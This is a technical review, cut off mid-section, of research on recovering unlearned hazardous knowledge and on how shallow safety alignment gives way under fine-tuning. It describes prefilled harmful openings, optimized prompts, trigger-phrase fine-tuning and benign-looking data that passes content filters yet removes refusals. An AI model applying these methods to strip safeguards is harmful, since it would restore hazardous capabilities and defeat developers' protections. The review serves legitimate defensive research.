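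One experiment on WMDP used part of a forgotten review article about ACE, an enzyme that regulates blood pressure, with the key terms replaced by nonsense words. Fine-tuning on this text restored nearly all the forgotten answers, while fine-tuning on nonsense questions in the same format as the test questions restored much less. However, the altered article still mentioned ACE by name, so it shared both form and topic with the forgotten text, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

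### When unrelated data restore knowledge

Two other studies seem to disagree on whether fine-tuning on unrelated data restores what a model has unlearned. Dang and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from models with variants of RMU, then fine-tuned them on different texts, and found that Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made Yi-6B unlearn a collection of paper abstracts and code, and fine-tuning on unrelated data restored most of its accuracy.

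Part of the confusion comes from the word "unrelated". Łucki and colleagues call their ten biology examples unrelated because they come from the retain set. Dang and colleagues call the same retain set "forget-relevant". Both studies found that training on general biology from this set restored the unlearned knowledge.

| Study | Unlearning | Later data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU, Zephyr-7B | Ten general biology texts | Biosecurity accuracy rose from 29.9% to 61.6% |
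| Dang and colleagues | RMU variants, Zephyr-7B | General biology | Knowledge returned |
| Dang and colleagues | RMU variants, Zephyr-7B | Wikipedia articles | Knowledge did not return |
| Dang and colleagues | RMU variant with a random vector, Zephyr-7B | Five hazardous cybersecurity texts | Biosecurity accuracy rose from 26.8% to 58.1% |
| Yoon and colleagues | TOFU, Llama 2 7B | Same authors, other questions | No names returned |
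| Yoon and colleagues | TOFU, Llama 2 7B | Other authors, same form | Up to 80% of names returned |
| Xu and colleagues | Strong gradient ascent, Yi-6B | Unrelated text | Accuracy rose from 0% to 65.7% |

One explanation fits most of these results, though none of the studies tested it directly. Later fine-tuning may restore knowledge when the new data triggers the suppression, because undoing the suppression then helps the model predict that data. Hazardous keywords trigger RMU's distortion, and general biology text probably contains enough of them to do so, while Wikipedia articles don't. Dang and colleagues had also used Wikipedia text in the retain term, so unlearning had preserved the model's activations on such text and left nothing for fine-tuning to repair.

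The cybersecurity result probably arose because the researchers had unlearned cybersecurity and biology together, so text on either subject set off the same distortion. Topic and form do not easily explain it, since web pages about code share neither with questions about biology. In the TOFU experiment, the suppression was tied mainly to stock phrases, and training on data with those phrases undid it. Yi-6B had lost accuracy on everything, so almost any text could help restore it.

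Łucki and colleagues' NPO and DPO models fit this explanation less well. The models' training had included general biology questions with correct answers, so more such questions shouldn't have set off the suppression. The suppression may have spread to these questions anyway, since they had the same multiple-choice format as the suppressed ones and both models had lost accuracy on MMLU. Łucki and colleagues also found that suppression can depend on format. An early DPO version, trained only on prompts in chat format, scored 28.7% on biosecurity questions in that format and 46.8% on the same questions without it.

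A model can resist relearning from a few examples and still retain the knowledge. Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random vector with meaningful directions, such as those for truthfulness or positive sentiment. After fine-tuning on five hazardous biology texts, the random-vector model had a retained effect of 0.13, the sentiment model 0.93 and the truthfulness model 1.13. But projecting out a few directions returned all three models to scores of about 63%, close to the original 63.9%. The truthfulness model's 1.13 is also suspect, because the same fine-tuning lowered its MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%.

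### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if later training restores forget-set accuracy to roughly its original level. Developers want forgetting that is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

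The outcome of relearning depends largely on how strong the unlearning was. In the following runs, Yi-6B was given 100 consecutive unlearning requests, carried out by gradient ascent, and then trained on the forget set. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate of unlearning | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, retrained | Retained effect |
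|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% | −0.03 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | −0.02 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.97 |

The retained effect of 0.97 was measured on a ruined model, so it means little without the model's accuracy on other data. The reversible results are also weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than they look, because training on the forget set teaches its contents directly. Xu and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose above its original level because unlearning had sharpened the model's representations, but retraining on the test texts is a simpler explanation.

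Accuracy after unlearning was very low in all three runs, so it did not show which damage was permanent. Xu and colleagues found a better indicator in the distance the average activations had moved along the two main directions of variation in the original model. This distance was about 10 and 12 in the reversible runs and 133 in the irreversible one.

RMU was also more durable at higher strength. At the two lower learning rates, retraining restored nearly all the lost accuracy. At the highest learning rate, retraining raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.3% to 45.5%, a retained effect of 0.44, while accuracy on the retain set recovered to 56.8%.

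Xu and colleagues compared sources of data by taking a model that gradient ascent had reduced to 0% and varying the amount of later training relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of later data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

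A test that stopped at 10% would have shown no effect from unrelated data. For abstracts and code, accuracy presumably measures how well the model predicts the next token, and a model that had never seen these texts could also do this fairly well. The study doesn't include such a model for comparison, so some of the recovery to 65.7% may come from general language ability.

Every attempt to restore the same model's accuracy without training failed. Storing its weights at 4 bits left accuracy at 0%, and reworded prompts, a standard jailbreak and five examples from the forget set in the prompt left it at 0.03% or less. Fine-tuning raised it to 78.2%.

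Łucki and colleagues, by contrast, raised the RMU model's biosecurity accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% with an optimized prompt. Their RMU model still worked on ordinary text, so the prompt only had to keep the distortion from starting. Yi-6B no longer worked on any text after 100 rounds of gradient ascent, and no prompt could repair its layers. Łucki and colleagues also optimized their prompt against unlearned models, while Xu and colleagues used fixed prompts. Quantization makes small, undirected changes to the weights, which are unlikely to reverse this damage. The failures on Yi-6B are therefore weak evidence about models that still work after unlearning.

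Xu and colleagues report one case that comes close to lasting removal. They combined gradient difference with a method that updates only the most influential weights, which lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it to only 31.5%, a retained effect of 0.93. However, accuracy on the retain set had fallen by 14 points. They call the forgetting "seemingly" irreversible, rightly, because they did not retrain this model on any of the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

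The largest unlearned model, Qwen3-14B, followed the same pattern as the smaller ones. After moderate gradient ascent, retraining raised its accuracy on the forget set from 48.4% to 77.0%. After unlearning with a learning rate 12 times higher, retraining raised accuracy only from 2.3% to 4.5%.

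## Shallow safety alignment and its loss in fine-tuning

Safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place but changes how it responds to certain requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this alignment is shallow, meaning that it changes the pretrained base model's token probabilities mainly at the first few positions of an answer, enough to begin a refusal. A deeply aligned model would return to refusing even after a harmful start.

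### Measuring depth token by token

Qi and colleagues compared two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models. They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. They gave both models the same request and the same first tokens of the answer, then compared the two predictions for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

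D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two models agree exactly. Here is an example with invented numbers and only three possible tokens:

| Position in the answer | Aligned model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I" 0.90, "Sure" 0.05, other 0.05 | "I" 0.10, "Sure" 0.60, other 0.30 | 1.76 |
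| 20 | "the" 0.50, "a" 0.30, other 0.20 | "the" 0.40, "a" 0.40, other 0.20 | 0.03 |

At position 1 the sum is 0.90 ln 9 + 0.05 ln(1/12) + 0.05 ln(1/6), or 1.977 − 0.124 − 0.090. In this example, the aligned model starts its answers very differently from the base model, but once a harmful answer is under way, the two make almost the same predictions.

In the real models, divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and 0.5 further in for Llama-3.1-8B. Alignment therefore reaches later tokens, but more weakly. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the baseline models assigned unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 log-probabilities that were on average 3.3 nats per token lower than those from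 unaligned models. Training in stages raised this gap to 9.0 nats.

Even a base model can look safe if its answer begins with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues let base models answer harmful requests freely, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma to 85.4%. When they forced the answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had safety training, began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base models had presumably learned in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training could get most of its effect by making such openings likely.

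### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training takes this shortcut. First, people who write examples for SFT don't write answers that start with instructions for a crime and then refuse. Second, RLHF scores the model's own answers, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize.

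Training can make a whole harmful answer improbable without touching most of it. If h is a harmful answer to request x and h₁ is its first token, then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁).

If a model never produces the first token of a harmful response, the probability of the full response is 0, even if the model would always complete it once given that token. In that case, anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest.

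*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the gradients of SFT and DPO concentrate on the early tokens and leave later predictions close to the base model's throughout training. The experiment with forced openings suggests why. Once a base model has begun a refusal, it already predicts the rest fairly well, so training has little to correct in the later tokens.

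Bach and colleagues describe shallowness as incomplete learning at later positions. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. They also found that the tokens the base model still favored more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. Safety training seems to change how the model writes in general, but the change is incomplete later in the answer.

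### What fine-tuning changes first

Fine-tuning also acts most strongly on the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and recorded the loss and gradient at each token position. Both were largest at the first few tokens, because a model that refuses gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability. The model's predictions also changed most at these positions. The share of HEx-PHI requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six.

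Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar effect on the early tokens. The chat model tends to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the responses in datasets for summarizing dialogues or writing database queries start directly with the answer. This mismatch again produces large gradients at the first tokens. Ten updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1% with the dialogue data and to 13.6% with the query data. After more than 600 updates, the shares were 25.5% and 14.9%, so the first ten accounted for 86% and 90% of the increase. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large early updates also disturb the opening words the model uses to refuse.

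### Training a model to return to refusal

The first of their two remedies teaches a model to refuse after it has already started to comply. It works in four steps:

1. Collect harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Qi and colleagues used 256.
2. Cut the harmful answer off after k tokens. Half the time k is 0, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.
3. Train the model to produce the refusal after the request and the truncated harmful answer.
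4. Mix in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, so that its other behavior stays the same.

If r is the refusal, h≤k the start of the harmful answer, and x′ and y′ an ordinary instruction and its answer, the loss is

L = −0.2 · E[log p(r | x, h≤k)] − 0.8 · E[log p(y′ | x′)].

The extra training raised the KL divergence at later tokens and made the model much less likely to continue a harmful opening. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% after. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

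### Limiting change in the first five tokens

The second remedy changes the later fine-tuning and leaves the released model as it is. Let r_t be the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to the training token at position t, divided by the probability the original aligned model gives it. The new loss is

L = −Σ (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log r_t),

where σ is the same function as in NPO. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient at each position multiplied by the weight

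w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t).

The weight w_t shrinks as a new answer becomes more likely, whereas NPO's weight shrinks as a forgotten answer becomes less likely. Training starts with r_t = 1, so w_t = 1, the same weight as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once a token's probability has tripled since training began, its weight is 0.2 if β_t is 2 and 0.95 if β_t is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest, so the model can learn later tokens almost freely but changes the first five only a little.

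They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The table compares these measures on Llama-2-7B-Chat by the share of HEx-PHI requests that got a harmful answer. The last column is for the model that had received the first remedy.

| Later training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Slow start only | Slow start and limit | Ordinary, after the first remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
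| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Math problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

If the base model's 68.6% is used as the original value, the retained effect of safety training was 0.67 after ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and −0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples. With the slow start and the limit, it was 0.97 and 0.95, respectively. These figures are rough because a base model isn't built to answer requests.

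When the fine-tuning data was harmless, nearly all of the protection came from the slow start. With the limit alone, the rate of harmful answers after training on dialogue summaries was 23.1%, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Every w_t is 1 at the beginning, so the first updates, which do most of the damage, are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. When the data was harmful, the slow start alone did not reduce the rate, while the limit alone reduced it to 29.1%.

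Qi and colleagues also tried the same β at every position. With β at 0.1, the model still gave harmful answers 86.2% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful examples. With β at 2, that rate fell to 0.5%, but the model barely learned from the math problems, solving 2.1% of new ones, against 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With β at 0.5, it gave 7.2% harmful answers and solved 34.8% of the math problems. The version that concentrates on early tokens did slightly better on both measures, at 4.6% and 37.4%.

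The first remedy is built into the model's weights, so it is included in every copy of them. The second works only if the defender runs the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the model can train it with the ordinary loss. Qi and colleagues had in mind companies that fine-tune models for customers, such as OpenAI, which will end self-serve creation of fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027.

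### Refusals lost to harmless data

The September 2026 study *When Safety Routing Breaks* repeated the test with newer models and Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. It again measured harmful answers on HEx-PHI.

| Model and test | Before | Full, 100 samples | Full, 5,000 samples | LoRA, 100 samples | LoRA, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
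| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The paper argues that refusal collapses while general ability declines only mildly. This fairly describes Qwen after 100 samples, but Llama lost 31% of its MMLU margin over chance after 100 samples and 93% after 5,000, so the 71.2% figure comes from a model with little general ability left. The LoRA result at 5,000 samples is better evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals specifically, because Llama's MMLU score fell by only three points.

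More refusal training beforehand didn't prevent the collapse. Two other versions of Llama, trained on 256 and about 10,000 safety examples, gave no harmful answers at first. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca samples, they gave harmful answers to 85.7% and 59.6% of the requests, respectively.

Earlier studies had attributed the loss of safety to a few unusual samples whose gradients conflict with safety training. To test this, the researchers ranked Alpaca samples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data, and trained on the 100 that conflicted least. The original Llama then gave harmful answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random samples, so avoiding conflict prevented about a third of the increase. A second ranking method gave 66.7%. On the version with 10,000 safety examples, that method led to more harmful answers than random selection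 did, at 70.6% against 63.4%. The paper concludes that conflicting gradients affect how severe the loss is, but that generic drift in the weights is enough to cause it. The selected samples may still have conflicted somewhat with safety training, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of drift.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked this drift during training. They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers and took the change in its weights as a "danger" direction. They obtained a "safety" direction in the same way, using DPO on safety preferences. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset, and measured how far the weights moved along each direction.

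The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. A safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped more steeply to below 1.0 after the movement had slowed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues infer that a model stays safe through some drift but quickly loses its safety beyond that. Qi and colleagues instead saw most of the loss in the first ten updates, though the two studies used different models, data and measures.

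The danger direction may also reflect what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does in general, because it came from SFT, as did the harmless training. The safety direction came from DPO. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution. In the weight matrices it examined, the change from ordinary Alpaca data had a cosine of 0.29 with the change from one harmful dataset. The change from other harmless data, which did weaken refusals, had almost the same cosine, 0.30.

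In October 2026, Wang, Hu and colleagues studied fine-tuning on harmless prompts that the model at first tends to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Like harmful data, these examples train the model to answer where it used to refuse. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples. Another model then scored the fine-tuned models' responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

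| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Harmless prompts it tended to refuse | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

A content filter flagged none of the examples in the middle column, so a provider that screens training data for harmful content would have let them through. In a smaller experiment, the effect grew with the initial refusal rate. Four sets of 100 prompts, which the model had refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time, led to scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Each score comes from a single run.

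However, a high initial refusal rate was not enough for fine-tuning on a dataset to make the model comply with most harmful requests. The model had refused 94% of the prompts in one dataset and 91% in another, but it complied with only 5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the first, compared with 69% after the second. The prompts in the first dataset shared a simple surface feature, so the model could learn an exception for them. The prompts in the second had no such feature, and the model became less inclined to refuse in general.

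Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples and found little or no loss of refusals. This seems to contradict the September study, but the fine-tuning method probably explains much of the difference. In the September study, LoRA on 100 samples didn't increase the same model's harmful answers either, and the collapse came with full fine-tuning.

### Does token depth explain the fragility?

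Qi and colleagues' explanation can be set out as an argument:

1. Safety training changes mainly the opening of an answer.
2. After a compliant opening, the model continues much as the base model would.
3. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the opening tokens most.
4. So a few updates are enough to turn refusals into harmful answers.

The evidence for the first and third premises is good, but the second is only partly true. Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided a fully harmful answer 43% of the time even with 40 harmful tokens supplied.

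In Bach and colleagues' results for four models, those that were easier to mislead with a harmful opening did not consistently lose more refusals in fine-tuning, although they should have if token depth determined fragility. A forced opening succeeded against Qwen3-8B 96.1% of the time, but after LoRA training on Dolly the model gave harmful answers to only 10.7% of direct requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 21.4% of direct requests after the same kind of training, even though a forced opening had succeeded against it only 23.0% of the time.

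Deepening alignment makes it last longer. Bach and colleagues trained models to stop favoring the base model's preferred tokens throughout harmful answers. Across the four models, this reduced the success of forced openings by 48% to 98% and harmful answers after later fine-tuning by 44% to 79%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues' first remedy worked equally well after fine-tuning. In every model, the benefit was greater against forced openings than against fine-tuning, so shallow alignment probably accounts for only part of the damage from fine-tuning. Both methods also added safety training, which may account for some of the gain.

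The two datasets with similar initial refusal rates both required the model to replace a refusing opening with an answer on nearly every prompt, but only one of them led to much harmful compliance. How far the change in openings generalizes therefore matters as well as how large it is. Defenses that act only on the first tokens can also fail. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which fine-tuned models began with a refusal and then complied anyway.

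*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent, then decide explicitly whether to comply or refuse, and only then write its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards correct decisions. The KL divergence produced by this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded during the reply. Across five multi-turn tests, Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but it also refused 20.4% of the harmless prompts in one test, up from 10.0%.

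When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was always safe, even before the reinforcement learning. Safety still depends on a short stretch of text, so fine-tuning on answers without the assessment and decision might quickly remove that safety. The main experiments tested attacks in conversation, not later fine-tuning.

### Few tokens, few directions or few layers

Researchers call alignment "shallow" when it depends on only a few tokens of the answer, a few weights or directions, or a few layers. Alignment can be shallow in one of these three senses without being shallow in another. For example, a single direction could influence every token of an answer, and the last layer could enforce refusal at the hundredth token as well as at the first.

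The experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Bach and colleagues are about tokens. The refusal direction, which drifts during fine-tuning, is a direction in the activations, and the May 2026 study is about directions in the weights.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. On average, the top direction of each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the sensitivity along the 64 leading directions, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. The paper also traced the switch from refusing to complying to the last layers. Those layer experiments examined only the first token of the answer, so they can't show whether alignment is equally concentrated in a few layers at later tokens.

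Fine-tuned models seem able to refuse less often without losing the ability to recognize harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. Simple classifiers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations, even in models that had begun to refuse less. This agrees with the conclusion of *When Safety Routing Breaks*, although a classifier's success doesn't prove that the model still uses the information.

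## Why suppressed behavior returns

Models that refuse less after fine-tuning can still recognize harmful requests, and models often retain answers that unlearning has stopped them from giving. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations of how later training brings suppressed behavior back, and each predicts something different about the resulting weights.

| Explanation | Prediction about the weights |
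|---|---|
| Removal adds a small block, and later training lifts it | The weights behind the behavior never changed, and later training cancels the change that removal made |
| Later training recruits another pathway | The change that removal made is still there, and other weights now produce the behavior |
| The edited model lies close to the original | Removal moved the weights only a short distance, so a small update is enough |
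| Later layers can still process the original model's activations | Only the earlier layers need to change back |
| Pretraining data outweigh the data used for removal | The weights drift back toward the pretrained model |

### A small block over an intact capability

The idea of a block comes from studies of small models in 2023 and 2024. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities and usually added a minimal transformation, or "wrapper", on top of them. Further fine-tuning on a task that needed a hidden capability revived it within a few gradient steps.

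Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same thing in ordinary language. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write fewer toxic continuations, and then compared the weights before and after. Their analysis treats an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ g(x·kᵢ) vᵢ.

The key vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds to the activation x, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The function g stays near zero for negative inputs. Some value vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

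DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic value vectors in place. Every set of weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the input to the toxic neurons away from their key vectors, so those neurons activated less. When the researchers enlarged only seven key vectors, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value, for a retained effect of −0.02.

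The capability had clearly survived. But Lee and colleagues restored it by hand, so their experiment doesn't show that later training would restore it the same way. The block's location also differed between studies, with wrappers in the last layers in the synthetic tasks and an offset spread over many layers in DPO. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model may explain the difference.

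Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small models on an artificial language in which a task and an object are unsafe only in combination. For example, "design" is unsafe with "bomb" but not with "cycle". They described the block on unsafe behavior as a matrix, ΔW, which is the change that safety training made to an MLP matrix W. ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and its output lay mostly in directions that the original W could not produce.

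They could also turn the block up and down by using

W(α) = W + αΔW.

Raising α from 0 to 1 increasingly separated the activations of unsafe inputs from those of safe ones. Raising it past 1 made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models showed similar separation.

Taken strictly, the block explanation predicts that later training moves α back toward 0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' measurements of weight drift count against this, since harmless fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B less safe but barely moved its weights along their "safety" direction. But that direction came from a separate DPO run, and Qwen3-8B's own safety training may have moved the weights in a different direction.

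### Another pathway around an intact edit

Embedded steering allows a more direct test because the developer knows what the edit changed. Glass and colleagues found that most refusals returned after supervised fine-tuning, even though training had undone only about 0.4% of the edit on average across all their runs. They suggest that the model may route the signal through existing circuits, since it could already refuse before the edit. Training can also be designed to create alternative routes. They cite two 2025 studies that made models resist attacks on the refusal direction without removing that direction. One simulated refusal ablation during training, and the other spread out the refusal signal.

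Language models have some redundancy even without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. This is self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They looked at the logit of the correct next token, which is the score the model converts into a probability. A head's direct effect (DE) is the part of this score that the head adds itself, without help from later components. Then

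self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. If replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Part of the compensation is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Losing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything else in the stream counts for more. For a head with no later components to compensate for it,

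Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

With made-up values of 15 for the logit and 1.02 for the ratio S/S′, losing the same head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% rescaling therefore produces nearly all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair in real models. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and erase less when that output is missing. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt.

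Self-repair is incomplete and noisy. On some tokens it restores almost nothing, and on others the model does better without the head. Self-repair also can't by itself explain why a behavior returns after fine-tuning, because it happens immediately. Glass and colleagues tested their edited models after any self-repair had taken place, and the models refused only 6% of harmful requests. At most, self-repair shows that models contain partial backups that later training could strengthen.

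A backup for refusal would also have to avoid the deleted direction, since the full projection stops every layer from writing along it. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that can each mediate refusal, so a backup could use one of the others. Lo, Cohen and Barez's deletion experiment also fits this explanation, because the concept of place names reappeared mostly in earlier layers than before. However, the steering experiments support another pathway only by elimination, since the edit was intact and something else must have produced the refusals.

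### A short distance from the original model

The best-controlled relearning experiment uses an image classifier. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) point out that it is hard to define the boundaries of a piece of knowledge in a language model, because nobody can list every text that taught it or everything the model could infer from the remaining texts. With an image classifier, researchers can specify exactly which pictures to forget, retrain a model without them, and count correct labels.

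The experiment used ResNet-18, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Typical pictures would have been useless for testing forgetting, because a network labels them correctly even without training on them. A network retrained without the unusual pictures labeled slightly under half of them correctly.

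Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forget set down to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned every network on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forget set stayed at about 50% for the retrained network but rose to nearly 100% for networks unlearned with three of the methods, a retained effect of about 0. The retain set can't have supplied the labels for the forgotten pictures, because the retrained network was fine-tuned on the same pictures and did not improve.

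The same pattern appeared with a larger network, two other image datasets, and a forget set drawn from all ten classes. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with images the network had never trained on. This makes sense if fine-tuning leads back to the original weights, which fit the retain set in particular.

Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties of the weights that predicted which networks would relearn. One is the L2 distance between the original weights θ_P and the unlearned weights θ_U:

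‖θ_U − θ_P‖ = √Σ(θ_U,i − θ_P,i)².

Methods that moved the weights only slightly were the easiest to reverse. The other property is linear mode connectivity. The researchers mixed the two networks,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_P + αθ_U,

and tested the mixtures between α = 0 and α = 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier separates them. The easily reversed networks had no barrier between them and the original. The retrained network had one, and so did networks from the more resistant methods.

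The researchers tested whether distance matters by designing methods to increase it. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network on the retain set. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 moves it about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Another method rewards distance directly. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method created a large barrier but less distance, and it resisted relearning less well, so the researchers consider distance the more reliable predictor. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

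Moving a network's weights far from their original values doesn't guarantee removal, because reordering the hidden neurons along with their connections can move the weights that far without changing the function the network computes. The noise probably worked because it disrupted what the network had stored, and the distance was a sign of that disruption.

Results from language models are broadly consistent with the image experiments. DPO barely moved the weights of GPT-2 medium, and RMU, which is easy to reverse, changes only three layers of Zephyr-7B. In experiments by Xu, Yue and colleagues, average activations moved more than ten times as far in the irreversible runs as in the reversible ones. None of these experiments tested whether the distance the weights move predicts relearning in a large language model, where moving them far might do much more damage.

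### Later layers that still accept the old activations

Removal may also leave a model's later layers able to use the signals they received before removal. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested this by combining the original model with its fine-tuned version. They ran both on the same text, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at a chosen layer with the original's, and let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation. They did this for every token of the answer, which is equivalent to running the original model's early layers followed by the fine-tuned model's late ones.

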